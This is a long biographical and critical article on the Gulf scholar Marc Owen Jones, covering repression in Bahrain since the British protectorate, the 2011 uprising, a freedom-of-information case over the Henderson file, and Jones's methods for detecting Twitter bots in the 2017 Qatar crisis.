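# Marc Owen Jones: career and work, from political repression in Bahrain to disinformation research in Qatar

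## Marc Owen Jones's career and the Gulf politics behind it

Marc Owen Jones is a scholar of the Gulf states who studies political repression and online deception. Since 2024 they have been associate professor of media analytics at Northwestern University in Qatar. Jones has written two monographs, *Political Repression in Bahrain* (2020) and *Digital Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2022). Digital authoritarianism here means the use of digital technology to surveil, deceive, harass or silence people for political control. Reuters, the BBC, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal have cited Jones's investigations, and in 2018 the New York Times took its "Quote of the Day" from Jones's analysis of disinformation about the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Jones's work most recently drew attention in October 2026, when *Manufacturing the Great Replacement* (Jones and Dsouza,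 2026) described a covert advertising campaign against Muslims, migrants, Qatar and Iran. The paper reported 533 million exposures in 30 countries. An exposure is a recorded showing of an advertisement or video, which does not prove that it persuaded anyone. Le Monde ran the story on the day of publication, according to a Bluesky thread by Jones (2026).

### Education and posts

Jones grew up in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. According to the author's note to Jones's *Social Media, Surveillance and Social Control in the Bahrain Uprising* (2017), they graduated from Cardiff University in 2006 with a degree in journalism, film and broadcasting, then spent a year teaching English in Sudan. Jones went on to complete a two-year master's in Arab world studies at Durham University in 2010, spending one of the two years studying intensive Arabic at the universities of Edinburgh and Damascus. The Arabic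 study mattered for their later research, much of which deals with Arabic-language Twitter.

After a short job as a research assistant at Leicester University, Jones began a doctorate at Durham in 2011, funded by a studentship from the North East Doctoral Training Centre. Bahrain's uprising began the same year. *Lessons from the Digital Coalface in the Post-Truth Age* (Jones, 2025) recounts that in 2012 the authorities banned Jones from returning to Bahrain for criticising government repression on social media. A contact in the country told Jones that their public posts were essentially the reason. Jones continued to work on Bahrain from abroad. They also joined Bahrain Watch, a group that investigates the Bahraini government, and began to receive death threats and rape threats. People impersonated Jones online, and a series of cartoons in 2013 showed Jones and other activists as agents of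 Iran. Attackers have since also called Jones a stooge of Qatar.

The title page of Jones's doctoral thesis, *Methods of Repression in Bahrain during the 20th and 21st Century* (2016), is dated November 2015. The degree and Durham's catalogue entry for the thesis both date from 2016.

Jones then held several short posts. Hamad bin Khalifa University lists one at Newcastle University in 2015–16. In the summer of 2016 Jones held a teaching fellowship in Germany, where they taught a master's seminar on the politics of the Persian Gulf, according to the University of Tübingen's *Marc Jones, PhD*. That autumn they moved to the University of Exeter's Institute of Arab and Islamic Studies, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a lecturer. The Exeter job focused on the history of the Arabian Peninsula and the Persian Gulf, according to a biographical page titled *Marc Owen Jones*.

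In 2018 Jones left Britain for Hamad bin Khalifa University in Doha, Qatar, where he was assistant and then associate professor of Middle East studies and digital humanities. (Digital humanities applies computational methods to subjects such as history and literature.) He was probably promoted in 2022, since the university's list of his posts divides the period at that year. In 2024 he moved to Northwestern's campus in Qatar. Over time, his job descriptions shifted from the history of a region to the analysis of media data.

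In 2021 the British Council in Qatar gave Jones its professional achievement award for alumni of British universities. Jones has also won teaching awards from Exeter and Hamad bin Khalifa, and *Foreign Affairs* named the 2022 monograph one of its books of the year for 2023. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Marc Owen Jones* lists fellowships at DAWN MENA and the Middle East Council on Global Affairs. DAWN does both research and advocacy, and it describes its experts' work as support for its advocacy. Jones once sat on the board of another campaigning body, the Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy, and on the academic freedom committee of the Middle East Studies Association.

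Jones has combined scholarship and activism from the start, and has been open about it. His thesis's methodology chapter has a section on "Evidence-Based Activist Research", and the acknowledgements end with "Up the revolution, in Bahrain and everywhere else!"

### Bahrain, its rulers and its protectors

Bahrain is a small island kingdom of about 1.5 million people, a little over half of them citizens. A 15.5-mile causeway joins it to Saudi Arabia, and Iran is 124 miles away across the water. The Al Khalifa, a Sunni Muslim family, have ruled since 1783, when they captured the main island from a Persian garrison. Most of their subjects belong to the other main branch of Islam, the Shia. Harvard Divinity School's *Political Mobilization in Bahrain* (2021) puts the Shia share at 70 per cent, while the Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* (2026), a briefing for the United States Congress,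 says only that they are a majority. Bahrain is the only Gulf monarchy with a Shia majority. Many Shia citizens complain that the state suppresses their political identity and keeps them out of high office, though some have risen to senior positions in government and business.

During the nineteenth century the Al Khalifa signed a series of treaties with Britain that had made Bahrain a protectorate by the end of the century. Britain controlled foreign and defence policy and in return recognised the Al Khalifa as the rulers. This arrangement lasted until Britain withdrew from the Gulf. Iran also claimed the islands, and in 1957 the Shah declared Bahrain his country's fourteenth province. A United Nations survey in 1970 found that the inhabitants wanted independence, Iran's parliament accepted the result, and Bahrain became independent on 15 August 1971.

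Officials in Tehran still occasionally revive Iran's claim to Bahrain. The Iranian revolution of 1979 worsened tensions by encouraging Shia political activism in Bahrain and Sunni suspicion of it. Accusations that opponents of the Bahraini government work for Iran draw on this history, as do the cartoons of Jones.

Saudi Arabia has been the dominant outside influence on Bahrain since the British left. It gives Bahrain substantial financial support, and most of Bahrain's oil revenue comes from a Saudi field whose proceeds go partly to Bahrain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* (2025), an earlier edition of the same briefing. The Saudi government cares who governs Bahrain because it fears that Bahrain's Shia might influence the Shia population in its own oil-rich Eastern Province.

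King Hamad bin Isa Al Khalifa has ruled Bahrain since 1999. He appoints all ministers and judges and the whole upper chamber of parliament. Voters elect the lower chamber, but no law passes without the agreement of the upper chamber and the king. For the first two decades of his reign, his uncle, Prime Minister Khalifa bin Salman, also held wide authority, especially over the internal security services.

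### The uprising of 2011

Protests began on 14 February 2011, during the wave of revolts across the Arab world. Security forces killed demonstrators, which brought more people into the streets with larger demands. The crown prince negotiated unsuccessfully with opposition parties, especially al-Wefaq, the most prominent Shia political society. On 14 March about 1,200 Saudi troops arrived in armoured vehicles to support Bahrain's security forces, and the next day the king declared a state of emergency. By the end of March the authorities had crushed the main protests, Amnesty International (2012) reported, although people in Shia villages went on holding smaller ones until the end of 2011. The state of emergency lasted until 1 June.

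The fullest account of these months comes from an inquiry that the king himself set up in July 2011. The Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry (2011) had five members, all of them specialists in law or human rights, under the chairmanship of Mahmoud Cherif Bassiouni. They presented their report on 23 November. The online magazine Jadaliyya reprinted the general findings, which were severe for a body that owed its existence to the monarch:

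- Thirty-five people died between 14 February and 15 April in connection with the events. The commissioners attributed 19 civilian deaths to the security forces. Five of the dead were themselves police or soldiers.
- The authorities arrested 2,929 people under the emergency decree and released 2,178 of them without charge.
- The commissioners received 559 complaints of mistreatment in custody, all but nine from Shia Muslims. They described beatings, electric shocks and sleep deprivation, and judged the mistreatment a deliberate practice, in some cases to extract confessions and in others to punish.
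- Employers in the public and private sectors dismissed more than 4,500 people for supporting or joining strikes that appear to have been lawful.

The commissioners also found that some demonstrators had targeted Sunnis and that mobs had killed four foreign residents. The government's evidence established no discernible link between Iran and specific incidents, but the commissioners said they could not check claims that rested on secret intelligence. They found no evidence of human rights violations by the Gulf troops who had come to help, so if Saudi Arabia shaped the crackdown, it did so mainly through something other than its own soldiers' conduct.

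The commissioners' findings on the media bear directly on Jones's later career. Six of the seven daily newspapers supported the government and the state controlled broadcasting, so the opposition turned to social media, where they found defamation, harassment and, in some cases, incitement.

The crackdown continued after the emergency ended. Courts dissolved al-Wefaq in 2016 at the government's request. In 2024 the king pardoned several thousand prisoners, many of them political, but leading opposition figures stayed in prison. Repression intensified again after war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026 and Iranian missiles and drones struck Bahrain. The state has since stripped dozens of people of their citizenship over pro-Iranian posts online. A dissident who had served more than a decade for a role in the 2011 uprising also died in custody. Prosecutors charged an intelligence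 officer with beating the dissident to death, a rare step in Bahrain.

### The Gulf crisis

In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Qatar denied this, and ties were not restored until January 2021. The dispute also took place online, which gave Jones a new subject. Jones had already written about automated propaganda on Twitter in 2016. In May 2017 Jones published a piece on Twitter bots and the hacking of Qatar's state news agency, and in August another on a bot army used against Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. Jones was then at Exeter and took the job in Doha the following year, so the interest in Qatar's opponents began before Jones was paid by a Qatari employer.

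### Bots, sockpuppets and disinformation

While studying online hate speech, Jones found that thousands of the anti-Shia tweets in the sample came from a Saudi television channel's bots, which are social media accounts that are run by software but pass for people. Anyone who took them for ordinary users would have thought such hatred was far more common than it was.

A sockpuppet account also has a false identity, but a person runs it. The advertising campaign that Jones and Dsouza documented included a network of at least 24 sockpuppet accounts that edited Wikipedia. A test designed to catch automation may miss such accounts, because a person can vary their wording and keep irregular hours in a way that a simple program does not.

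Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads with intent to deceive. In one case from Jones's 2025 essay, an account later linked to an Iranian influence operation approached a Saudi activist in Washington and asked for help sharing fabricated articles made to look as if they came from real news sites. If the activist had believed the articles and shared them in good faith, the people behind the account would still have been spreading disinformation, because they intended to deceive.

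Both kinds of fake account can post true statements. They misrepresent who is speaking, and often how many people are speaking. Working out who runs or pays for them is a separate task, called attribution, which Jones says is difficult most of the time.

### Three disputes

Jones's career raises three disputes. One is over how far Bahrain's protectors, first Britain and then Saudi Arabia, explain the repression there. In the thesis, Jones argues that they had a marked effect on how severe the repression was and what form it took. Jones also allows for the resources available, the attitudes and aims of those in power, and the nature of the threat they faced.

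Another question is how well anyone outside a social media company can identify and count fake accounts. Jones reports that for months during the Gulf crisis, bots or trolls produced most tweets that mentioned Qatar. That finding depends on distinguishing bots and paid trolls from sincere partisans who tweet very often.

A final question is how far readers can rely on Jones's findings, since much of his recent work exposes campaigns against Qatar and he works for a university there.

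## Repression in Bahrain: the Durham thesis, the book and Bahrain Watch

In *Marc Owen Jones, Political Repression in Bahrain (New Texts Out Now)*, an interview with Jadaliyya, Jones recalls starting at Durham just before the uprising with plans for a doctorate on social media, then dropping them as the scale of the crackdown became clear. Jones had only dim childhood memories of the unrest of the 1990s, as something that happened to other people. The term "state repression" seemed to Jones to make sense of what was now happening, from police beatings to propaganda.

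Jones now asked how Bahrain's rulers had contained challenges to their authority since the end of the First World War. His thesis won a dissertation prize from the Association for Gulf and Arabian Peninsula Studies.

### Four kinds of repression

Jones defines repression as anything a dominant group does to keep power by destroying, disarming or appeasing those who might threaten it. Political scientists often limit the term to force. Christopher Davenport, whom Jones cites throughout, defines it as the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions against people who challenge the state. Jones wanted a wider definition because Bahrain's rulers had also relied on exile, gifts and the courts, and because vigilantes and private companies had helped them. He sorts the methods of repression into four categories.

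Statecraft covers political and economic methods. The Al Khalifa hand out *makramāt*, royal gifts of jobs, cash or plots of land, and can withhold them from people who cause trouble. Personal integrity violations are physical harm, detention and threats. In March 1972, for example, police arrested more than 500 people after strikes and demonstrations that Amnesty International called non-violent, and released about 400 of them shortly afterwards.

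Legal repression works through statutes and trials. Under the State Security Law of the 1970s, the authorities held some people without charge for three to seven years. Information control includes censorship, propaganda and surveillance. Jones examined more than 3,000 interior ministry tweets, state news agency statements, articles and videos from 2011 to 2014, and found that officials and their supporters portrayed protesters as violent agents of Iran who wanted a theocracy. He gathered this material through daily reading, not random sampling, so it shows that the portrayal existed but not how common it was.

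The sociologist Jennifer Earl has warned that repression, if defined too broadly, can become a "theoretical umbrella" that covers everything and explains little. Jones's definition is broad enough to include limited democratic reform, provided that rulers intend it to weaken the opposition without changing who holds power. Without that condition, jailing an opponent and granting an opponent's demands would both confirm the theory. Jones therefore needs evidence of what the rulers intended, usually in writing.

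### Sources and standpoint

Much of Jones's evidence comes from British records. For the years up to 1947 he used the India Office records in the British Library, and from then until about 1982 the files of the Foreign Office and its successor. He also used the private diary of Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's rulers from 1926 to 1957, along with American diplomatic cables and reports by human rights organisations. The British government usually keeps its files closed for thirty years, so the diplomatic papers available to him ended in the early 1980s. For later years he depended much more on human rights groups, journalists and, for 2011, the king's commission of inquiry. Comparisons between the earlier and later decades therefore rest on different kinds of evidence.

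When Amnesty and British diplomats disagreed, Jones generally trusted the diplomats, who had better access. That seems reasonable for establishing who ran the police, but it is riskier for judging how well the British behaved, because the diplomats had an interest in the answer.

Jones studied the uprising itself through what they call a virtual ethnography, taking part in the online community of Bahraini activists for years while studying it. They followed events on Twitter, talked to activists and noticed how the possibility of surveillance changed their own behaviour. Jones named activists only with their explicit permission, used encrypted email and never took an unknown source's account of an event at face value.

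Jones writes that the thesis rests on "ideological opposition to structures of power" that promote exploitation or inequality, and hopes that exposing repression will help its victims. Jones adds in a footnote that studying repression does not commit the researcher to supporting every movement that suffers it. Jones did not seek interviews with Bahraini officials or access to official statistics, doubting that these would yield valid data for a study meant to deconstruct government propaganda. The thesis's account of the rulers' reasoning therefore relies largely on what they told foreign diplomats.

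### Britain's restraint and Saudi Arabia's influence

Jones's central argument about the protecting powers is that Britain made Al Khalifa rule more durable but also restrained some of the family's harsher impulses. After independence in 1971, British influence shrank, Saudi influence grew, and the state became more violent, especially towards the Shia. He is more cautious about Saudi Arabia's role, writing that its influence "perhaps enabled" the harsher side of Al Khalifa rule.

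British officials were directly involved in torture. Belgrave, who also commanded the police, wrote of using "methods of a mild Spanish Inquisition" in 1926 to get information about an attack on a British official. In 1932 he beat several detainees until they talked, and noted that this was "very barbarous and illegal". Another British officer, Captain Parke, ordered an interrogation in which police tied men up and put lighted paper between their toes. Jones says that earlier writers on Bahrain had not dealt with this involvement. The claim about British restraint is therefore only relative, in that torture seems to have been less systematic before independence than after it.

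### Deaths in custody, 1976–86

The argument is easiest to test on the deaths of eight political detainees in custody between 1976 and 1986. Amnesty and the British Parliamentary Human Rights Group believed that torture had killed at least six of them.

Jones begins his explanation with control of the police. By 1973 the prime minister, Khalifa bin Salman, made the final decisions on internal security. Two British officers still held senior posts. Jim Bell was chief of police, and Ian Henderson was head of Special Branch, which gathered political intelligence. In March 1975 the British diplomat Robert Tesh reported that both men had lost much of their access to the prime minister and now answered to a Bahraini interior minister.

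The authorities used the 1976 murder of a newspaper editor, Abd Allah al-Madani, to justify a crackdown on the left. Another British diplomat, Edward Given, wrote that the murder "removed the restriction on the interrogation of Popular Front suspects". The Popular Front was a left-wing revolutionary group. Two men arrested after the murder, Muhammad Ghulum Busheri and Said al-Uwaynati, died under torture. The law gave police a further incentive to torture, because they could hold prisoners for months without outside contact and courts could convict on a confession alone.

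In the 2020 book, Jones concludes that the hardliners' growing control of the security services "correlated with, and more likely caused" the increase in torture. The best evidence is Given's letter, which records a change of policy and the reason for it. Two deaths followed almost at once. A third diplomat, Roger Tomkys, wrote in 1982 that the most brutal torturers were Bahrainis and that some of the Al Khalifa encouraged them to be tougher.

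Independence alone, however, explains little about the timing of these deaths, because the first came five years later. A political murder, a new detention law, the Iranian revolution and an alleged coup plot all fell within the same few years, and eight deaths are too few to separate their effects. Police were also making mass arrests, which could have raised the number of deaths even if they treated each prisoner no worse than before. Jones acknowledges that human rights groups were also watching more closely, but thinks the rise was real. Jones also describes the evidence on torture from the 1940s to the 1960s as hard to come by, so the earlier level of torture is uncertain.

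Tesh's letter also casts doubt on Jones's view that the lack of interrogations before 1976 was part of Henderson's relatively restrained approach. Tesh wrote that Henderson was "no longer allowed to detain or interrogate", and regretted that the power of deterrence had dwindled as a result. That sounds more like a limit Bahrain's government had placed on Henderson than one he had placed on the police. Jones has better evidence of restraint from the 1960s, when police following Henderson's methods were not allowed to arrest suspected dissidents, and a surprise Red Cross visit in 1965 found nothing suspicious.

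The documents are good evidence that the decision to permit interrogations in 1976 led to deaths, but weaker evidence that British officers had previously been preventing them. There is almost no evidence about Saudi Arabia's role, since Jones's account of these deaths quotes no Saudi order or official. It would help to have the interior ministry's instructions, yearly figures for arrests and deaths going back to the 1960s, and a comparison with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which left British protection in the same year as Bahrain.

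### Other explanations

Some scholars would explain repression by the type of regime. Eva Bellin, for instance, attributes the durability of Arab autocracies to the unusual will and capacity of their security forces, and other researchers find that liberal democracies generally repress less than autocracies. Jones replies that a ruling family dependent on a foreign protector does not fit neatly into any category. The Al Khalifa ruled both before and after 1971, so "monarchy" cannot by itself explain a change between the two periods. A defender of the approach could fairly answer that a British protectorate and an independent monarchy are different types of regime, but would then be conceding much of Jones's point about protectors.

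Statistical studies that compare many countries have few consistent findings, but one is that governments repress more when they face a domestic threat. Jones objects that such studies seldom explain why officials chose one method over another, and that their results conflict on basic matters such as whether repression reduces dissent. The finding about threats also fits Bahrain awkwardly. In 1980 the Shia festival of Ashura passed peacefully, yet the prime minister then had about 650 Shia arrested. Henderson thought the arrests would backfire. Still, the statistical approach has an advantage over Jones's, because a study of a single country can't hold the threat constant while the protector changes.

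Sectarian explanations overlap with Jones's. Toby Matthiesen has argued that Gulf rulers use sectarianism to survive, and Staci Strobl that it shapes policing in Bahrain. Jones accepts that prejudice against the Shia runs through the security forces, and gives it considerable weight in explaining mass arrests. The deaths of Busheri and al-Uwaynati followed a campaign against leftists and came before the Iranian revolution, so fear of Iran cannot explain how the deaths began, though it may well explain some of the later severity. After the revolution, the police saw "virtually no visible signs of support" for Ayatollah Khomeini among Bahrain's Shia. In the early 1980s courts sentenced 73 people over the alleged coup plot, which the authorities blamed on the Islamic Front for the Liberation of Bahrain, but the prime minister said that the plotters "didn't represent anything dangerous to us"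 and that the state had to act strongly anyway.

### The Henderson file

The British government holds that its close relations with Bahrain help to bring about reform. Officials defended that view against Jones in a freedom of information case.

On 10 June 2013 Jones asked the Foreign and Commonwealth Office for a withheld part of a file on Bahrain's internal politics. It recorded a conversation between Henderson and a British diplomat, David Tatham, on 1 December 1977, about a year after the change of policy on interrogation. Henderson had helped to suppress the Mau Mau uprising in colonial Kenya before moving to Bahrain, where former prisoners accused him of complicity in torture. He always denied it. According to Jones's evidence in the case, the Metropolitan Police investigated and concluded in 2008 that there was no realistic prospect of a conviction.

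The Foreign Office refused the request on 2 August 2013, saying disclosure would damage relations with Bahrain. Jones asked for an internal review two days later and heard nothing for months. Officials later said they could not find the emails, and blamed a change of mailbox. In April 2014 Jones complained to the Information Commissioner, who regulates such requests. The Foreign Office then confirmed its refusal, but in June it released a copy with passages blacked out.

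That September, the Information Commissioner's Office upheld the remaining redactions in its *Decision notice* (2014). After reading the hidden passages, it accepted that they would give a "genuinely informative insight" into Bahrain's security situation in the 1970s, but concluded that they would not address Jones's particular concerns about British complicity in abuses. The passages might therefore be relevant to the argument of the thesis without settling the accusations against Henderson.

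Jones appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal (2015) heard the case on 10 and 11 March. Jones called it "completely absurd" to suggest that a conversation nearly forty years old, with one of the speakers now dead, could harm Britain's durable relationship with Bahrain. Jones pointed out that the relationship had survived public criticism of Bahrain by British ministers in 2011 and 2012. Jones also argued that openness about past abuses would help Bahrainis to reconcile, and that disclosure might clear British officials of suspicion as well as confirm it.

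Edward Oakden, the Foreign Office's director for the Middle East, gave evidence for the government. Bahrain let the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force use its territory free of charge, and its king had agreed to pay for a more permanent naval base. Britain was also advising Bahrain on police reform. Oakden argued that if Bahrain's rulers thought confidential exchanges might become public, they might accept less of that help, as had happened in other countries. He added that other Gulf governments would also take notice.

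The judge and two other members of the tribunal heard part of Oakden's evidence in a closed session. They ruled unanimously on 29 April that the Foreign Office should release some more material from the 1977 record and from Oakden's witness statement. They said the rest could stay secret because releasing it would harm relations with Bahrain, and the public interest in avoiding that harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

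They did not have to decide whether British advice was making Bahrain's police less violent. The thesis gives the government some support here, since Jones argues that British influence once moderated the Al Khalifa. But British officers were running the police then, whereas by 2015 Britain was offering advice that the king could decline. Jones also found that diplomats put good relations ahead of pressing for reform. In 1982 the diplomat J. C. Moberly was unwilling to press Bahrain on torture for fear of harming the relationship.

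### From thesis to book

Cambridge University Press published *Political Repression in Bahrain* in July 2020. Jones (2020) kept a chapter for each of the four categories, replaced the thesis's methodology chapter with one on a "repression playbook", and extended the discussion of information control to fake news. The book also adds to the thesis's account of Jamal Ali, one of the eight who died in custody. The local press attributed his death in 1980 to kidney failure, but British officials privately acknowledged that police had beaten and electrocuted him. The new detail is that a Bahraini workers' union took the death to the International Labour Organization, which dismissed the complaint partly because of what the government said about his kidneys.

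In the book's *Conclusion* (2020), Jones argues that democratic reform has not moderated repression, which has become worse in many respects.

The publisher's endorsements of *Political Repression in Bahrain* include praise from Gerd Nonneman of Georgetown University, who called it the "only systematic scholarly examination" of repression in Bahrain's politics. The sociologist Abdulhadi Khalaf also endorsed the book, but he was not a detached judge, since Jones builds on his work throughout the thesis and thanks him in the acknowledgements. Independently of the publisher, SEPAD (2020), a research project on sectarianism, announced an online event on the book for October 2020, with Strobl as discussant. Her research on sectarianism and the police made her well placed to question how much of the repression the protecting powers explain.

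Khalaf also wrote the foreword to *Bahrain's Uprising* (2015), which Jones edited with the researcher Ala'a Shehabi while he was a doctoral student. In *New Texts Out Now*, Shehabi and Jones say they wanted several points of view on the revolt, especially from people it had directly affected. In their own chapter, they describe Bahrain as a state in which one ethnic group, the ruling family, has captured public institutions to protect its wealth and power, a description that the thesis adopts.

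### Bahrain Watch and the entry ban

Jones's online research led to an invitation to join Bahrain Watch, a group of volunteers who campaigned for transparent government and worked together mainly over the internet. Accounts differ on whether the group began in 2011 or in February 2012. Jones joined as a member, later became a director, and worked on projects including PR Watch and the Unauthorised Tour.

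PR Watch publicised which public relations firms had worked for Bahrain's government. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked 17 of these firms to respond. Five did, eleven did not, and one said it did not comment on client work, according to the centre's *Bahrain Watch* page. In a February 2012 article for Index on Censorship, Jones singled out the company Olton, whose software could reportedly identify "ringleaders" on social media. Universities in Bahrain had already dismissed dozens of students over material on their Facebook profiles. Jones worried that a firm hired to look after a government's reputation might end up collecting evidence against that government's critics.

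Jones cites Bahrain Watch reports in the doctoral thesis and writes that many of their own research projects merged with the group's goals. Working with the group gave Jones access to people with technical skills and first-hand knowledge, but it also means that Bahrain Watch reports cannot independently confirm Jones's claims.

The 2012 entry ban and the online harassment came while Jones was working on the doctorate. In 2011 people had called Jones both "a true Bahraini" and "a traitor to Bahrain". The harassment gave Jones direct experience of some of the methods they were studying. That experience does not show who organised the harassment, and angry government supporters could have produced much of it without instructions.

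The ban did more damage to the research. Jones could no longer visit villages, attend trials or talk in person to Bahrainis who backed the government, and the people most willing to talk online were activists and exiles. That probably tilted the account of 2011 towards the opposition. The ban had less effect on the history, where Jones reached at least one conclusion that many activists would dislike. Jones suggests that Henderson, known to opponents as the "Butcher of Bahrain", may have tempered the excesses of hardliners. Some of the evidence comes from Henderson's own conversations with British diplomats, so it needs checking. Historians with different politics can do that in the National Archives, where most of the files are open, but they cannot check Jones's private conversations with activists in the same way.

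## Twitter bots, fake journalists and digital authoritarianism

In June 2016 Bahrain's government stripped Isa Qassim, a prominent Shia cleric, of his citizenship. Jones, then teaching in Tübingen, searched Twitter for the cleric's name and found 628 tweets, 219 of which contained the same sentence calling Qassim a terrorist. Each of the 219 seemed to be an original tweet by an ordinary Arab man, not a retweet.

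### The sectarian accounts of 2016

Brian Whitaker, a former Guardian journalist, also noticed an odd number of tweets about Bahrain. In ten minutes he counted 59 new tweets with the hashtag #bahrain, against 20 for #egypt. He reported Jones's explanation on Al-Bab (2016). Jones had collected 10,887 #Bahrain tweets from a 12-hour period and traced 5,556 of them, or 51 per cent, to suspicious accounts. Those tweets contained only four different messages.

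*Automated sectarianism and pro-Saudi propaganda on Twitter*, which Jones wrote after moving to Exeter, describes the signs that the accounts were automated. Almost all their tweets came through TweetDeck, a program for running several accounts from one machine. The accounts were created in batches, about 100 over four days in August 2013 and about 200 over five days in June 2014. Most had between 30 and 60 followers. Jones checked about ten new accounts and found that each had first posted an obscure Arabic saying from Twitter's website, then switched to TweetDeck. Whitaker found that one apparently pious account used a photograph of a male model living in Vancouver.

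All this is strong evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts, but weaker evidence that software was running them. Jones conceded that cheap human labour could have done the same job. Better evidence of automation came from the tweets' metadata, where Jones and the researcher Bill Marczak found the name of Diavolo, a program that posted automatically through TweetDeck.

The accounts mostly shared videos from Saudi 24, a satellite channel, with text praising the Saudi government. Jones now says that the bots belonged to a Saudi channel, but the published evidence shows only that they promoted one. In the original article, Jones left open whether a state, a public relations company or a wealthy individual was responsible.

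Jones and a colleague from Bahrain Watch reported the findings to Twitter, which suspended 1,800 accounts, according to Bahrain Mirror's *Twitter Suspends 1,800 Twitter Accounts for Spreading Repeated Sectarian Tweets* (2016). Jones says the company thanked them but acknowledged only "spam-like" behaviour, without saying that the accounts were fake. He thought the real problem was the pretence of grassroots opinion.

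The suspensions did little lasting damage to the network. Around the start of 2020, Jones estimated in Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's bot army flourishes as Twitter fails to tame the beast* that it still had up to 3,700 accounts and posted more than 2,500 tweets a day. Its earlier size is much less certain. In his first article, Jones suggested that there might be up to a million such accounts, including dormant ones used as fake followers, while the later article cites an earlier estimate of tens of thousands.

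Jones also built a bot that replied to accounts posting hate speech and asked the users whether they thought their tweets were sectarian, according to *Twitter Bots and Hate Speech in Persian Gulf Countries*, Bruns's (2017) notes on a conference talk. Many users agreed that their tweets were sectarian and said the targets deserved it.

### Finding bots by their birthdays

The Gulf crisis was a much larger case for Jones to study. *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends* (Jones, 2019) relies mainly on the dates when accounts joined Twitter, a method simple enough for activists in the region to use.

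Jones first picked hashtags that attacked a person or organisation and were trending in Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates. He also collected tweets containing the Arabic word for Qatar. A program saved the tweets as they appeared, before anyone could delete them.

Jones then plotted the accounts' creation dates to see whether many had been created around the same time. New accounts with few followers can create a trend only by tweeting in large numbers, so their operators tend to set them up in bulk. In a sample of 29,444 tweets mentioning Qatar, taken on 27 May 2017, an average of 318 accounts dated from each month between March 2012 and March 2017, while 3,470 dated from May 2017 alone.

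Jones then examined the accounts in the spike. Most posted from Twitter's website, had similar numbers of followers, used generic profile pictures and never interacted with anyone. Many existed mainly to retweet critics of Qatar. A tweet by Turki Al-Sheikh, an adviser to the Saudi royal court, had about 2,116 retweets in the sample, and Jones attributed about 1,600 of them to bots.

The paper draws on nine samples, with almost 147,000 tweets between them. The counts of bots are approximate.

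| Search term (translated) | Date | Tweets | Bot accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar is the bankroller of terror | 20 May 2017 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Qatar | 27 May 2017 | 29,444 | 5,000 |
| Al Jazeera insults King Salman | 28 May 2017 | 33,000 | 4,375 |
| Qatarael and its treachery | 29 May 2017 | 15,712 | 2,000 |
| We demand the closing of the channel of pigs | 23 June 2017 | 8,107 | 2,831 or 7,542 |
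| Reduction in benefits to Qatari soldiers | 7 July 2017 | 22,627 | 5,000 |
| Leave Tamim | 22 August 2017 | 11,054 | 2,100 |
| Qatar | 1 January 2018 | 9,786 | 1,769 |
| Our hearts are with Tamim but not the two Hamads | 12 January 2018 | 2,050 | 1,050 |

The paper's most striking figure comes from the hashtag "channel of pigs", a pun on Al Jazeera's name. Jones attributes about 5,800 of its tweets, or 71 per cent, to 2,831 bots. But the paper's list of samples gives 7,542 bots for the same hashtag, and its closing summary gives the 71 per cent as a share of accounts rather than tweets. The safest reading is that bots wrote about 71 per cent of the tweets on this one hashtag. Jones chose the paper's hashtags because bots were common on them, so they show how bad the problem could get, and an average across them would mean little.

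### What the bots were for

Some of the accounts posed as Qataris who had turned against their emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani. In January 2018 a hashtag professing love for Tamim but not for "the two Hamads", his father and a former prime minister, became the top trend in Qatar. The accounts using it included 463 that had joined Twitter on a single day, 2 April 2017. A commentator circled the word "Qatar" on several profiles, all belonging to bots, as proof that Qataris were coming to their senses.

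In August 2017 Saud al-Qahtani, then an adviser to the Saudi royal court, similarly announced that "Leave Tamim" was the top trend in Qatar and warned that anyone who used foreign forces to suppress a peaceful Qatari movement would face severe punishment. Jones found that many of the accounts behind the trend were bots and that most gave their location as Saudi Arabia.

Bots also helped false stories reach the news. One account shared a screenshot of a fake Reuters article saying that Qatar had cut public salaries by 35 per cent. Bots then promoted a hashtag about cuts to soldiers' benefits, and BBC Arabic reported that it was trending.

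One group of 234 accounts, whose biographies attacked the Qatari royal family, was created in April 2017. The following month, hackers set off the crisis by falsely attributing inflammatory remarks to the emir, so somebody seems to have been preparing a campaign in advance, though Jones did not establish who. The bots' messages matched the demands that Saudi Arabia and its allies were making of Qatar, which is consistent with a government operation, but also with the work of a contractor or a zealous supporter.

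Twitter later provided better evidence of state involvement. *Saudi Arabia*, a summary by the Australian research institute ASPI, covers 11,318 accounts that Twitter attributed to state-backed operations in Saudi Arabia. The accounts were most active around the blockade of Qatar. This makes Saudi involvement in the wider campaign much more likely, though it doesn't identify who owned the bots Jones had found.

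Qatar's supporters also had bots. Ben Nimmo of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined the hashtag "Tamim The Glorious" for the BBC's *The online war between Qatar and Saudi Arabia*. One post received 201 retweets within a couple of seconds, and a hundred accounts posted 1,410 times in five hours. Jones had looked for hashtags that attacked someone, and most of those in the paper attacked Qatar, so the paper can't show which side used more bots.

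### Newcomers, old accounts and false positives

An account's creation date is a fairly crude clue to whether it is a bot. Real people also join Twitter during political crises, so some of the 3,470 accounts created in May 2017 may have belonged to Saudis or Qataris who wanted to argue about the news. The method can also miss bots, because an operator can buy old accounts or create new ones over many months.

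Jones addresses the first problem with the second round of checks, on followers, wording, profiles and interactions. The paper also reports that machine-learning tools trained on Jones's labels achieved recall, the share of known bots found, of 95 to 100 per cent. The known bots were accounts that Jones's method had already labelled, so the result shows that software can reproduce Jones's judgements, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong. The paper deals less fully with older accounts. Jones recognises that operators buy bots as well as create them, but doesn't estimate how many the method misses.

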